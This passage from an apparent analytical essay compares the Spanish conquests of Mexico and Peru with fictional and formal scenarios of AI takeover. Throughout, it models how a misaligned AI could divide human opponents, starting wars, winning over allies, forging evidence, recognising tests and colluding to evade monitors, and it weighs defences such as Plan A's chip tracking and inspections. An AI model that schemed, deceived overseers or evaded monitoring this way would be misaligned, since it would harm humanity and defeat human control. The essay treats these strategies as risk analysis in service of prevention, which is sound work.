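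Shulman argued that an AI could play the same role, with stronger threats and larger rewards to offer. In that case, "human factions trying to navigate things for themselves" might do much of the work of subjugating humanity. He claimed only that the history makes this more plausible. Patel added the example of the British East India Company, which allied with one Indian kingdom against another and slowly spread across the subcontinent.

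Patel also pointed out that better technology doesn't always decide a war, since the Taliban and the Vietcong used old weapons and still outlasted American forces. Shulman replied that in both wars the Americans could destroy any fixed position, but could not suppress person-to-person violence under the legal and ethical limits they accepted. He expects an AI to be especially good at suppressing such violence, because it could watch everyone through the cameras and microphones in billions of phones. The Spaniards had no such surveillance, and in Peru they were still putting down rebellions 40 years after Pizarro arrived.

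### What historians correct

According to Kokotajlo's essay, Cortés took the Aztec emperor, Montezuma, hostage and ruled through him. Matthew Restall, a historian at Penn State, thinks this never happened. Most of the story of a timid Montezuma comes from a letter Cortés wrote to the king of Spain, according to Kirkus Reviews. After studying Montezuma's supposed surrender of November 8, 1519, Restall said in Publishers Weekly's *Questioning the Conquest* (2017) that many of the accepted facts were not facts.

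The historian Jorge Cañizares-Esguerra describes an alternative account of the conquest in a 2019 review of Restall's *When Montezuma Met Cortés*. In this account, Montezuma's envoys sent the Spaniards through enemy territory to wear them down. About 250 of them reached the capital, many badly injured. Montezuma kept them for nine months in palaces near his zoo and gardens, as curiosities that added to his prestige.

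In Restall's account, the Tlaxcalans made several of the decisions that people usually credit to Cortés. They chose the route to the capital, including a detour to Cholula, where the Spanish and Tlaxcalan force massacred the local lords. Cortés later told his king that he had struck first to prevent treachery. Restall thinks the Tlaxcalans planned the massacre to punish Cholula for leaving their alliance and joining the Aztecs. He also sees the final siege of the capital as a war among native factions, in which leading families of the city of Texcoco switched to Tlaxcala's side.

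Tlaxcala had stayed outside the Aztec empire for decades, the archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), so it was not the subject city thinking of rebellion that Kokotajlo's summary suggests. Its people fought the Spaniards in September 1519 before joining them, and they offered tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the land, food and a safe place to retreat to. Carballo rejects the idea that the Tlaxcalans betrayed their own people, since the Aztecs were their enemies.

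Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards later betrayed their allies and broke their treaties with them. The outcome for Tlaxcala was more mixed. It won recognition as a semi-autonomous "Indian Republic" for the rest of the sixteenth century, and its warriors helped Spain conquer land from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States. Tlaxcalans rewrote their history to protect these privileges. One of their illustrated chronicles shows them welcoming Cortés with turkeys, although they had at first fought him.

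Carballo thinks the allies expected a different result because their idea of empire differed from Spain's. A dominant Mesoamerican city taxed its subjects but did not try to run their politics or religion, whereas Spain wanted direct control. The allies may have made a sensible prediction of what a victorious Mesoamerican power would do, without realising that Spain was a different kind of power. A government that hosts Agent-4 could make the same mistake by expecting it to behave like a demanding foreign patron, which would need its clients alive.

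These corrections weaken Kokotajlo's claim about cunning. HistoryNet reports that Restall calls Cortés "a mediocre captain" and thinks he mainly survived a civil war among native peoples. Kokotajlo anticipated this objection in his essay, arguing that if the conquerors had no advantage in cunning, they won with even less than he supposed. That works if the Spaniards won in 1521, but on Restall's reading, native powers defeated the Aztecs with Spanish help, and the Spaniards came to dominate them afterwards.

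In Kokotajlo's reading, an AI wins by outmanoeuvring people, whereas in Restall's it doesn't have to outwit anyone, because people who already want to fight each other invite it in and cannot get rid of it later. Both Montezuma and the Tlaxcalans seem to have thought that they were using the Spaniards. An AI could exploit such confidence with far less skill than U3 needs to forge a war.

### Smallpox and disarray

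Readers of the essay, including Matthew Barnett, objected that Kokotajlo had said too little about disease. The Aztec and Inca empires both suffered epidemics to which Europeans had much more resistance. Afonso had no such help, but he captured ports rather than overthrowing a large empire. So none of the three cases shows a small force bringing down an empire that disease had not struck.

Kokotajlo conceded that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption". He later withdrew this caveat, saying that three long history books had convinced him his original claims were correct.

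In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he also recorded forecasts before reading a 1,400-page nineteenth-century history of both conquests. He was 80% confident that after reading it he would give Cortés more than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox. Afterward, he thought the chance was definitely above 10% and possibly above 50%, partly because smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, including prominent Tlaxcalans, and partly because Cortés had ruled all Mexico for several months before the disease arrived.

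The second reason fails if Restall is right that Montezuma was never a puppet. The alliance with Tlaxcala is better evidence. It began in 1519, before the smallpox epidemic, so the Tlaxcalans cannot have joined because of the disease.

Troop numbers alone are not enough to judge how much disease mattered. Kokotajlo estimates that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had. Even if disease had killed nine-tenths of the city's warriors, the rest would still have outnumbered the Spaniards by about 100 to 1. But an epidemic can do more damage than the death toll suggests, since it also kills commanders, heirs and farmers. In Peru, an epidemic struck before Pizarro arrived and was followed by a war between two brothers for the throne.

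Even with the caveat, much of Kokotajlo's argument would still hold, because civil wars, revolts and wars between great powers are common enough that an AI able to wait might find one to use. An AI might also cause such disarray itself, as U3 does in Clymer's story with a war and then a pandemic. That story fits the disease explanation of the conquests better than it fits Kokotajlo's explanation, since U3's pathogens do most of the damage and its human allies matter less. U3 can also offer a vaccine, which the Spanish could not.

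If a modest advantage is enough only against opponents who are already in trouble, the conquests provide little evidence about a misaligned AI that appears in a stable world and cannot disrupt it. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 succeeds while American politics is growing calmer, so the conquests are a poor guide to that part of the scenario.

### Hand-picked successes

Kokotajlo addresses the charge of cherry-picking, since anyone can find three spectacular conquests in world history. He started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be similar stories from the same period, and found Afonso by searching. He argues that three such successes from one small region within a few decades can't be a coincidence, and adds that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas.

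When someone at the June 2020 talk asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo recalled half a dozen to a dozen parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Cortés and Pizarro nearly ended the same way. He thought there had probably been failed attempts to conquer India too, but did not know.

Cortés and Pizarro both defeated large American empires, but two wins are a small sample. If each expedition had an independent 30% chance of success, both would succeed 9% of the time. The wins were not in fact independent, because Pizarro interviewed Cortés before setting out and copied much of his strategy, and he might have lacked a plan if Cortés had failed.

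A reader who replied to Kokotajlo's predictions thought he was overlooking the places where Europeans failed. The reader said the Portuguese achieved little in Japan and even less in China, and were one minor power among many in India. The reader recommended reading Restall, and added that the Aztec and Inca empires were fairly new and very unpopular, while the Maya, who were already more fragmented, were harder to conquer.

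Kokotajlo replied that slow or incomplete control still counts as conquest if the victims have lost any realistic chance of expelling the invaders. He is concerned with how long that chance lasts. This is a fair answer on Mexico, but it does not address the Maya or Japan, where the chance lasted much longer.

The Maya don't fit divide-and-rule well, since they were the most divided of the three peoples but a conqueror had to defeat them one place at a time. A conqueror seems to have gained most from an empire with one capital, one ruler and many resentful subjects, where winning over the subjects and taking the capital delivered most of the territory. The modern world, with nearly 200 states and no capital, is more like the Maya. But a few governments and companies control most of the chips, and may soon control most of the weapons, so an AI that gained the chips and weapons might not need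 to go from state to state.

### What carries over to an AI

The conquerors could learn about their opponents much faster than their opponents could learn about them. Kokotajlo found in his later reading that the Incas had no idea what had happened to the Aztecs. They let Pizarro past their forts and came unarmed to the meeting where he seized their emperor, Atahualpa. The Aztecs did better than Kokotajlo had expected. From the moment Cortés arrived, they had excellent intelligence on where he was and how many men he had, but they did not know what he would do.

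An AI would start out knowing far more than Cortés, who had heard only rumours of a rich empire. It would have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and might be reading its opponents' messages. But people can also study an AI in ways the Aztecs could not study Cortés. They can copy it, question the copies separately, and put it in staged situations to see what it does. These tests are useful only if the AI cannot tell that it is being tested, and both U3 and Agent-4 learn to recognise tests.

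The Aztecs also could not strike at Spain, which kept sending ships whatever happened to any one expedition. An early AI's opponents, by contrast, own the machines it runs on. Kokotajlo notes that claiming to represent a large and distant state helped Cortés and Pizarro get audiences with emperors. An escaped AI would have to build that kind of backing, and Agent-4 tries to do so by persuading many governments to host it.

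Cortés may also have been in a hurry, because he had sailed against his superiors' wishes and success was probably his best protection from arrest. Shulman expects some AIs to face similar pressure, because a newer generation may replace an AI that waits. An early attempt would come from a weaker AI, so people would have a better chance of defeating it and learning from it. If the attempt involved a pathogen, however, the harm would outweigh those benefits.

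Kokotajlo was astonished that the conquistadors won while fighting each other, and asked why no local ruler had played one Spanish faction against another. He suspected that the Spaniards were "united in the ways that mattered", and he expects AIs to be good at coordinating too. Local rulers would also have had to understand quarrels among foreigners whose language and politics they did not know. Governments today know which companies build the leading AIs and that those companies compete, so they are better placed to try the same tactic.

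The largest difference may be that people have been warned about AI. The Tlaxcalans had little reason to see a few hundred battered foreigners as a danger to every state in Mexico, and no one from a conquered empire had come to tell them. In 2023 Shulman pointed out that leading scientists were already warning about AI. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the risk, and Yoshua Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a pause. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with them, dismissed such fears.

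Shulman thought this put governments in a much better position than if every expert had told them not to worry. But he expected officials to choose which expert to believe. An official who cares only about staying ahead of a foreign rival could promote LeCun's view and keep developing AI at full speed. A Tlaxcalan lord who hated the Aztecs enough might have dismissed a warning about Spain in the same way.

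## Whether dividing opponents makes takeover easier than direct force

In his essay on the conquistadors, Kokotajlo disputes a claim he had heard from several people, including the researcher Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, that a conqueror needs more power than everyone else combined. In his summary, this means a conqueror would have to start out as strong as China or the United States, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. On this view, one AI was unlikely to get that far ahead, because AI progress would probably spread across many places at once.

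A conqueror can need much less power when its opponents are divided than when they all fight on the same side.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical world, three states have strengths of 50, 35 and 15, and the stronger side always wins. An AI that fights all three at once needs a strength above 100 to win.

Suppose the AI first starts a war between the two largest states, and each loses 60% of its strength. They fall from 50 and 35 to 20 and 14, and the third state still has 15, so the AI needs more than 49 to defeat all three. If instead there is no war and the third state joins the AI, the other two have 85 and the AI's ally has 15, so the AI needs more than 70. If the AI manages both, its opponents have 34 and its ally has 15, so it needs more than 19.

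| What the AI does first | Strength against it | Ally's strength | Strength the AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0 | above 100 |
| Starts a war between the two largest states | 49 | 0 | above 49 |
| Wins over the smallest state | 85 | 15 | above 70 |
| Both | 34 | 15 | above 19 |

When the AI wins over a state, its opponents lose that state's strength and the AI gains it. Winning over a state with 15% of the world's strength therefore narrows the gap between the two sides by 30 percentage points.

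The war reduces the strength the AI needs by 51, but only if the two largest states fight with the forces they already have. Countries at war usually build weapons faster. If the two states grew to two and a half times their original strength before losing 60%, they would end up where they began, and the AI would again need a strength of more than 100.

The AI also has to keep its plot secret. Let *p* be the chance that someone discovers the plot in time, and assume that the three states then unite against the AI with all their strength. An AI with a strength of 60 that tries to start the war wins unless someone discovers the plot in time, so its chance of winning is 1 − *p*. It could instead wait and hope to grow past 100 before anyone notices. Dividing its opponents is the better plan only if 1 − *p* is greater than the chance that waiting works.

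Suppose the AI's strength doubles every six months, and each month brings a 5% chance that people find out what it is doing. An AI that starts at 60 passes 100 in about four and a half months and has an 80% chance of staying hidden until then, so it should plot only if *p* is below 20%. An AI that starts at 25 needs a year and has about a 54% chance of staying hidden, so it can accept a *p* of up to 46%. To win, though, it would need both the war and the ally.

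A weaker AI has more to gain from dividing its opponents, but it may also be worse at forging documents and persuading presidents. Plots to divide opponents therefore suit an AI that is unusually good at deception relative to its physical strength, or one that cannot wait. In the Compete for Control scenario, Agent-4 expects the United States to leave it far behind, so it has almost no chance of quietly outgrowing everyone. That makes an estimated 10% chance of takeover worth considering, especially with a deal to fall back on.

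All this assumes that an undiscovered plot always works. If such a plot started the war only half the time, the AI would have to compare waiting with (1 − *p*)/2.

It is uncertain how much skill an AI would need to take over. Kokotajlo wrote in 2020 that an AI could probably take over if it were as far above the cleverest people as they are above the average person.

### Takeover without a quarrel

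Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AIs could defeat all of humanity combined. His main argument relies on large numbers of AIs rather than exceptionally intelligent ones. He assumed that the AIs would have roughly human abilities and, for the sake of argument, that they would work together against people.

Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same chips to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is over 1,000 times the number of people who work for Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more chips and find ways to use the chips more efficiently, until there were billions of copies.

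Karnofsky's figure for the number of AI copies is about a thousand times the number of Agent-4 copies that OpenBrain runs, although Agent-4's greater speed makes up some of the difference. His figure depends on training being extremely expensive. A company that trained a human-level AI cheaply would own fewer chips to run copies on.

Even several hundred million AI copies are no use if people switch them off. Karnofsky admits that this risk would make takeover harder, and thinks the AIs would need a "headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers and factories safely. He suggests they could recruit people to rent it for them, using money, threats and promises of good treatment later. They might also make a deal with a government. Other countries might hesitate to attack the site while the AIs' plans were unclear.

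Karnofsky's scenario requires some people to side with the AIs, or at least to disagree about whether to bomb them, though it does not require a world war. Takeover by direct force therefore still includes some dividing of opponents at the beginning, when the AI is easiest to stop.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a stronger claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they hold that people lose control by default if they build superhuman AI. In the invented example, such an AI would have a strength far above 100, so its opponents' quarrels would hardly matter.

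The book's story about an AI called Sable includes a global pandemic with several waves, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which explains how a video version departs from the book. A disease can spread between countries that are not in conflict, but governments that distrusted each other would probably respond to it more slowly.

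The critical essay *unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on vague theory, parables and fiction where readers would expect evidence. The Sable story takes up one of the three parts of their book. The objection is fair and also applies to Clymer and *AI 2027*, but it matters more for a book that claims near-certainty than for a writer who says his story is not a prediction.

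*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (Gwern, 2022) tells the story of an AI called Clippy and a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful very quickly. A faster takeoff gives people less time to unite, so the AI has less reason to divide them. Rivalry still plays a part before Clippy appears. According to *Clippy²*, a short account of the story, an earlier accident had warned humanity about AI and led to an agreement on safety rules, but research continued under competitive pressure.

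In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment, which can happen even if no AI plans a takeover. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AIs fill these roles, institutions have less and less reason to do what people want. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, similarly expect that people who became economically useless would eventually lose their political bargaining power.

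If people hand over 10% of whatever they still control each year, after seven years they control 48%, and the AIs have most of the world without having defeated anyone. Competition also drives this, since a company or country that refused to hand work to AIs would fall behind those that did. There is no conspiracy to expose, but a treaty could slow the process.

### What disunity costs in two formal models

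In the invented example, the stronger side always wins, whereas in Park and Tegmark's model it is only more likely to win. They had in mind a movement to stop AI from replacing human workers, rather than a war, but the mathematics is general.

One side is divided into *m* parts and the other into *n*, and the second side's total strength is *s* times the first's. They fight one battle at a time along a line, each using one part of its strength. The first side wins each battle with probability 1/(1 + *x*), where *x* = *sm*/*n*. Each victory moves the front one step, and the war ends when one side has no ground left. The first side wins the war with probability (1 − *x*^*m*)/(1 − *x*^(*m*+*n*)), or *m*/(*m* + *n*) if *x* = 1.

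Suppose the AIs are united and twice as strong as people. People have a 33% chance of winning if they are also united, about 24% if they are split into two groups, and 17% if they are split into three. If people are united and the AIs are split into four groups, people's chance rises to 52%, so the two sides have equal reason to divide each other.

Park and Tegmark prove that against a strong enough opponent, a side is most likely to win if it is completely united, and that its chance of winning falls towards zero as it splits into more and more parts. Splitting up can help against a weak opponent, because the opponent then has to win more battles. If the AIs had only a fifth of people's strength, people would win 83% of the time as one part and 90% as three. The parts in this model fail to combine but never fight each other, so a real war between them would presumably do more damage.

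In the model, each member makes a one-time sacrifice to unite and benefits every year if its side wins. It should support uniting only if the total value of winning, multiplied by the rise in the chance of winning, exceeds that sacrifice. In the example above, going from two parts to one raises the chance by about 9.5 percentage points, so winning has to be worth at least 10.5 times the sacrifice. A government that would have to give up its lead in AI might not think winning is worth that much.

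Park and Tegmark name five attitudes that stop members from contributing. A member may care too little about the future, underestimate the harm, expect to gain from the other side's victory, think defeat is certain, or think victory is certain. An AI could encourage any of these without forging a document. Agent-5's test results make officials feel safe, while Agent-4's letter gives leaders a reason to expect a gain. Park and Tegmark find remarks by AI company leaders that would have similar effects if believed, but say the remarks don't prove an intent to divide anyone.

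They also give examples from war. In Italy in 1796–97, Napoleon had 38,000 troops against 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians, and defeated the Piedmontese before he turned on the Austrians. In North Africa during the Second World War, a British force of 36,000 defeated 150,000 Italians and captured 130,000 of them, because the Italian positions were too far apart to support each other. This supports the general point that a larger force can lose if it cannot act together, but the Italians were not quarrelling, so it is weak evidence of how easily an outsider could cause a quarrel. Like the conquests of Mexico and Peru, these victories are hand-picked.

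In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers the more basic question of why the two sides would fight at all. War destroys part of what they are fighting over, so both should usually prefer a deal. Rival AIs might prefer one for the same reason.

If an AI has a 10% chance of winning, as in the Compete for Control scenario, and war destroys 20% of the prize, fighting gives the AI an expected 8% of the original prize and humanity 72%. Any deal that gives the AI between 8% and 28% is better for both than fighting.

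Goldstein expects such deals to fail for two main reasons. The sides may disagree about who would win, since an AI's abilities are hard to measure and there has never been a war like this. They may also be unable to trust each other, because an AI that keeps getting stronger can demand a better deal later, which gives people a reason to attack before then.

The paper treats humanity as one side and doesn't consider what happens if people are divided. Suppose the AI expects people to quarrel and puts its chance of winning a war at 50%, while people expect to unite and put the AI's chance at 10%. The AI will not accept less than 40% of what is at stake, and people will not offer more than 28%. No deal is possible, even if both sides reason well from what they believe. Human disunity can therefore cause a war that the AI loses, and a visible agreement to act together might prevent one.

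Goldstein also borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a mob of twenty people faces one man with six bullets. The mob can overpower him, but only if it coordinates. Goldstein applies this to AIs, and suggests building them with different designs so that they think differently and find it harder to coordinate.

### Why dividing people may be harder than it looks

In his response to *AI 2027*, Buterin argues that the AIs might not win so easily because defenders will have advanced technology too. One of his conditions is that local authorities run the world's physical security, including protection against germs and drones, and don't all take orders from Consensus-1, the AI that ends up in control in the scenario. Governments could fail to meet this condition if they get lazy and all depend on one company, such as the data-analysis firm Palantir, or they could meet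 it by combining locally developed systems with open-source ones.

Buterin's plan relies on a useful kind of division, in which many defenders use separate computers so that an AI has no single system to corrupt. The danger in the scenarios comes from governments that will not cooperate, and they can cooperate without buying the same software.

In the invented example, better defence would increase the strength the AI needs, but dividing its opponents would still help. If every defender's strength counted double, the AI would need more than 200 against all three states together, more than 98 after the war, and more than 53 with both the war and the ally.

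One reader of Buterin's essay agreed that local defences might prevent a sudden knockout but doubted that they would stop Consensus-1 from winning a war. The reader argued that France would have to protect its power grid from hackers and also beat an army of robots and drones made in both the United States and China.

Someone suggested that the US military could buy AI from several companies so that no single AI commanded everything. That seems sensible, and governments may want several suppliers anyway, but it would not help if the AIs colluded. One reply was that America could build an army that would survive betrayal by OpenBrain's AIs but wouldn't, because doing so would put it behind China, officials have already decided the AIs are safe, and the AIs would talk them out of it. The first two reasons are about people, and the rivalry with China can keep defences weak even if no AI encourages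 it.

Discovering an AI's plot may also unite its opponents. In Clymer's story, the two governments sign an emergency treaty within weeks of attacking each other. But in the invented example, a treaty after the war leaves the AI facing 49 instead of 100, because the treaty does not restore lost weapons. A warning before the war would help far more, as would channels that already exist when it comes. The modest talks between the United States and China could help in this way.

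People might not unite even after a clear warning. Goldstein thinks many would be overconfident because they would struggle to see AIs as anything but obedient machines. A government that is certain of winning has little reason to make concessions to unite with a rival. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would stop the threat in time. He points out that in civil wars and revolutions, people go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance to act together.

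War also damages the AI, which runs on chips that belong to the countries at war. Suppose it loses 60% of its strength in the fighting, as the two largest states do. It then needs a starting strength of more than 122 to have more than 49 left, and would do better to fight everyone at once. The war helps the AI only if it loses less than 51% of its strength, the share that the three states lose in total.

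U3's hidden bases and scattered copies limit this damage, and Agent-5 avoids it by stirring up an arms race instead of a war. Of the plots in these scenarios, the war most reduces the calculated requirements for takeover, but it is also the most likely to hurt the AI that starts it.

Goldstein raises the further complication that data centres may be inside cities. People fighting an AI might hesitate to bomb their own neighbourhoods, which would protect it. Two countries at war might hesitate less to bomb each other's cities.

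### What tabletop exercises can show

Kokotajlo says that upheavals like those in the Compete for Control scenario happen "quite often" in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises. His remark is the closest thing to a result from those exercises.

This is weak support for divide-and-rule, since Kokotajlo does not say how often the players acting as AIs caused the upheaval, or how often they won because of it.

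A person also plays the misaligned AI in these exercises, so it uses tricks that people can think of in an afternoon, several of which already appear in *AI 2027*. The moderator decides whether a forged order fools an officer, and that decision can determine the outcome. The exercises therefore test how human leaders respond to confusion better than they test what an AI could do to them.

The organisers could test the claim more directly by running the same game in two versions, one in which the players for the United States and China can talk privately whenever they like and one in which they can't. If AI players won 20% of games with private talks and 40% without them, the organisers would need roughly 80 games of each version to have a good chance of telling the difference from luck, and *AI 2027* drew on about 25 exercises in all.

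Goldstein recommends wargames as one way to reduce disagreement about who would win. A government whose officials had lost several such games might think harder about the value of a joint response.

### What would make division harder

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan for avoiding the outcome the earlier work describes. It is a recommendation written as a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

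The story in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it suits them. The plan therefore has to work for two governments that expect each other to cheat.

Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, so inspectors can follow each new chip to a licensed buyer. Most existing chips sit in huge data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records help to find the rest. The group estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of all chips. The countries would then move these chips to licensed data centres where each side can inspect the other. The group calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% would need more than ten years to become dangerous.

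Several parts of Plan A are relevant to the plots in the scenarios. Agent-5 frightens generals with claims they cannot check about secret Chinese weapons. Plan A would put American inspectors inside Chinese data centres, and both countries would confine the fastest economic growth to special zones that all parties monitor. The growth itself could otherwise start an arms race. If two equal economies grew by 150% and 100% a year, the first would be about nine times the size of the second after ten years.

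Under the agreement, other countries would get data centres on their own territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth, which covers much of what Agent-4 offers them in its letter. But they would be observers with very little real say, so a government that resented depending on Washington might also resent depending on both Washington and Beijing.

Inside the data centres, AIs from other companies and countries would watch each AI and report anything suspicious to people. Internet connections would be so slow that an AI would need decades to copy its weights out. If an AI escaped or came close, people would be ready to trade with it instead of treating it only as an enemy. The monitoring is the weak point because it relies on AIs reporting each other, and current models have sometimes protected each other without being asked. The slow connections and the searches of people entering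 and leaving would work even if all the AIs were cooperating.

The plan also includes measures in case the deal fails. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains that each country could hold a kill switch for the data centres its rival builds after the deal. Countries could also build new data centres abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, for example. A government that saw its rival cheating could then destroy those data centres without killing people in the rival's homeland. This should make war less likely, but an AI that wanted to start a war could exploit a kill switch by forging evidence of cheating or pressing the switch itself.

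Plan A does little about forgeries on other subjects. Inspectors in a data centre could not tell the CIA whether China was about to invade Taiwan, for example. But being used to working together might make officials in both countries quicker to call each other and ask.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also proposes a coalition led by the United States and China and relies on tracking chips. It would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model, halting dangerous advances until people could make them safely. People could keep using today's AI. Supporters of Plan A worry that going too slowly is also risky because agreements decay. An AI that could wait would only have to outlast the treaty. Astral Codex Ten points out that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026, and that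 the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

The group doubts that its plan will happen. According to 80,000 Hours, the chance of Plan A or something like it is 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that individual authors put the chance at 3–15%, and that their analysis implies about a 48% chance that the agreement collapses or is badly damaged within ten years. Together, these last two figures imply a 2–8% chance that the agreement comes into force and survives a decade intact.

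Friedman mainly objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. A commenter on the group's announcement similarly objected that most politicians do not connect AI with China in the way the plan requires. Both have a point, because the technical parts of the plan explain how two suspicious governments could check on each other, but the governments in the scenarios fail at an earlier step. In *AI 2027*, China offers a treaty and the American President turns it down because he is winning.

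Axios reports that the group wants a deal between all the major powers, with several companies in several countries developing AI slowly. Kokotajlo has since suggested a smaller first step, telling 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to do the same. He argued that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow China too. An AI could not block this first step by frightening Beijing. It would have to influence the companies and officials in Washington, who already have their own reasons to object.
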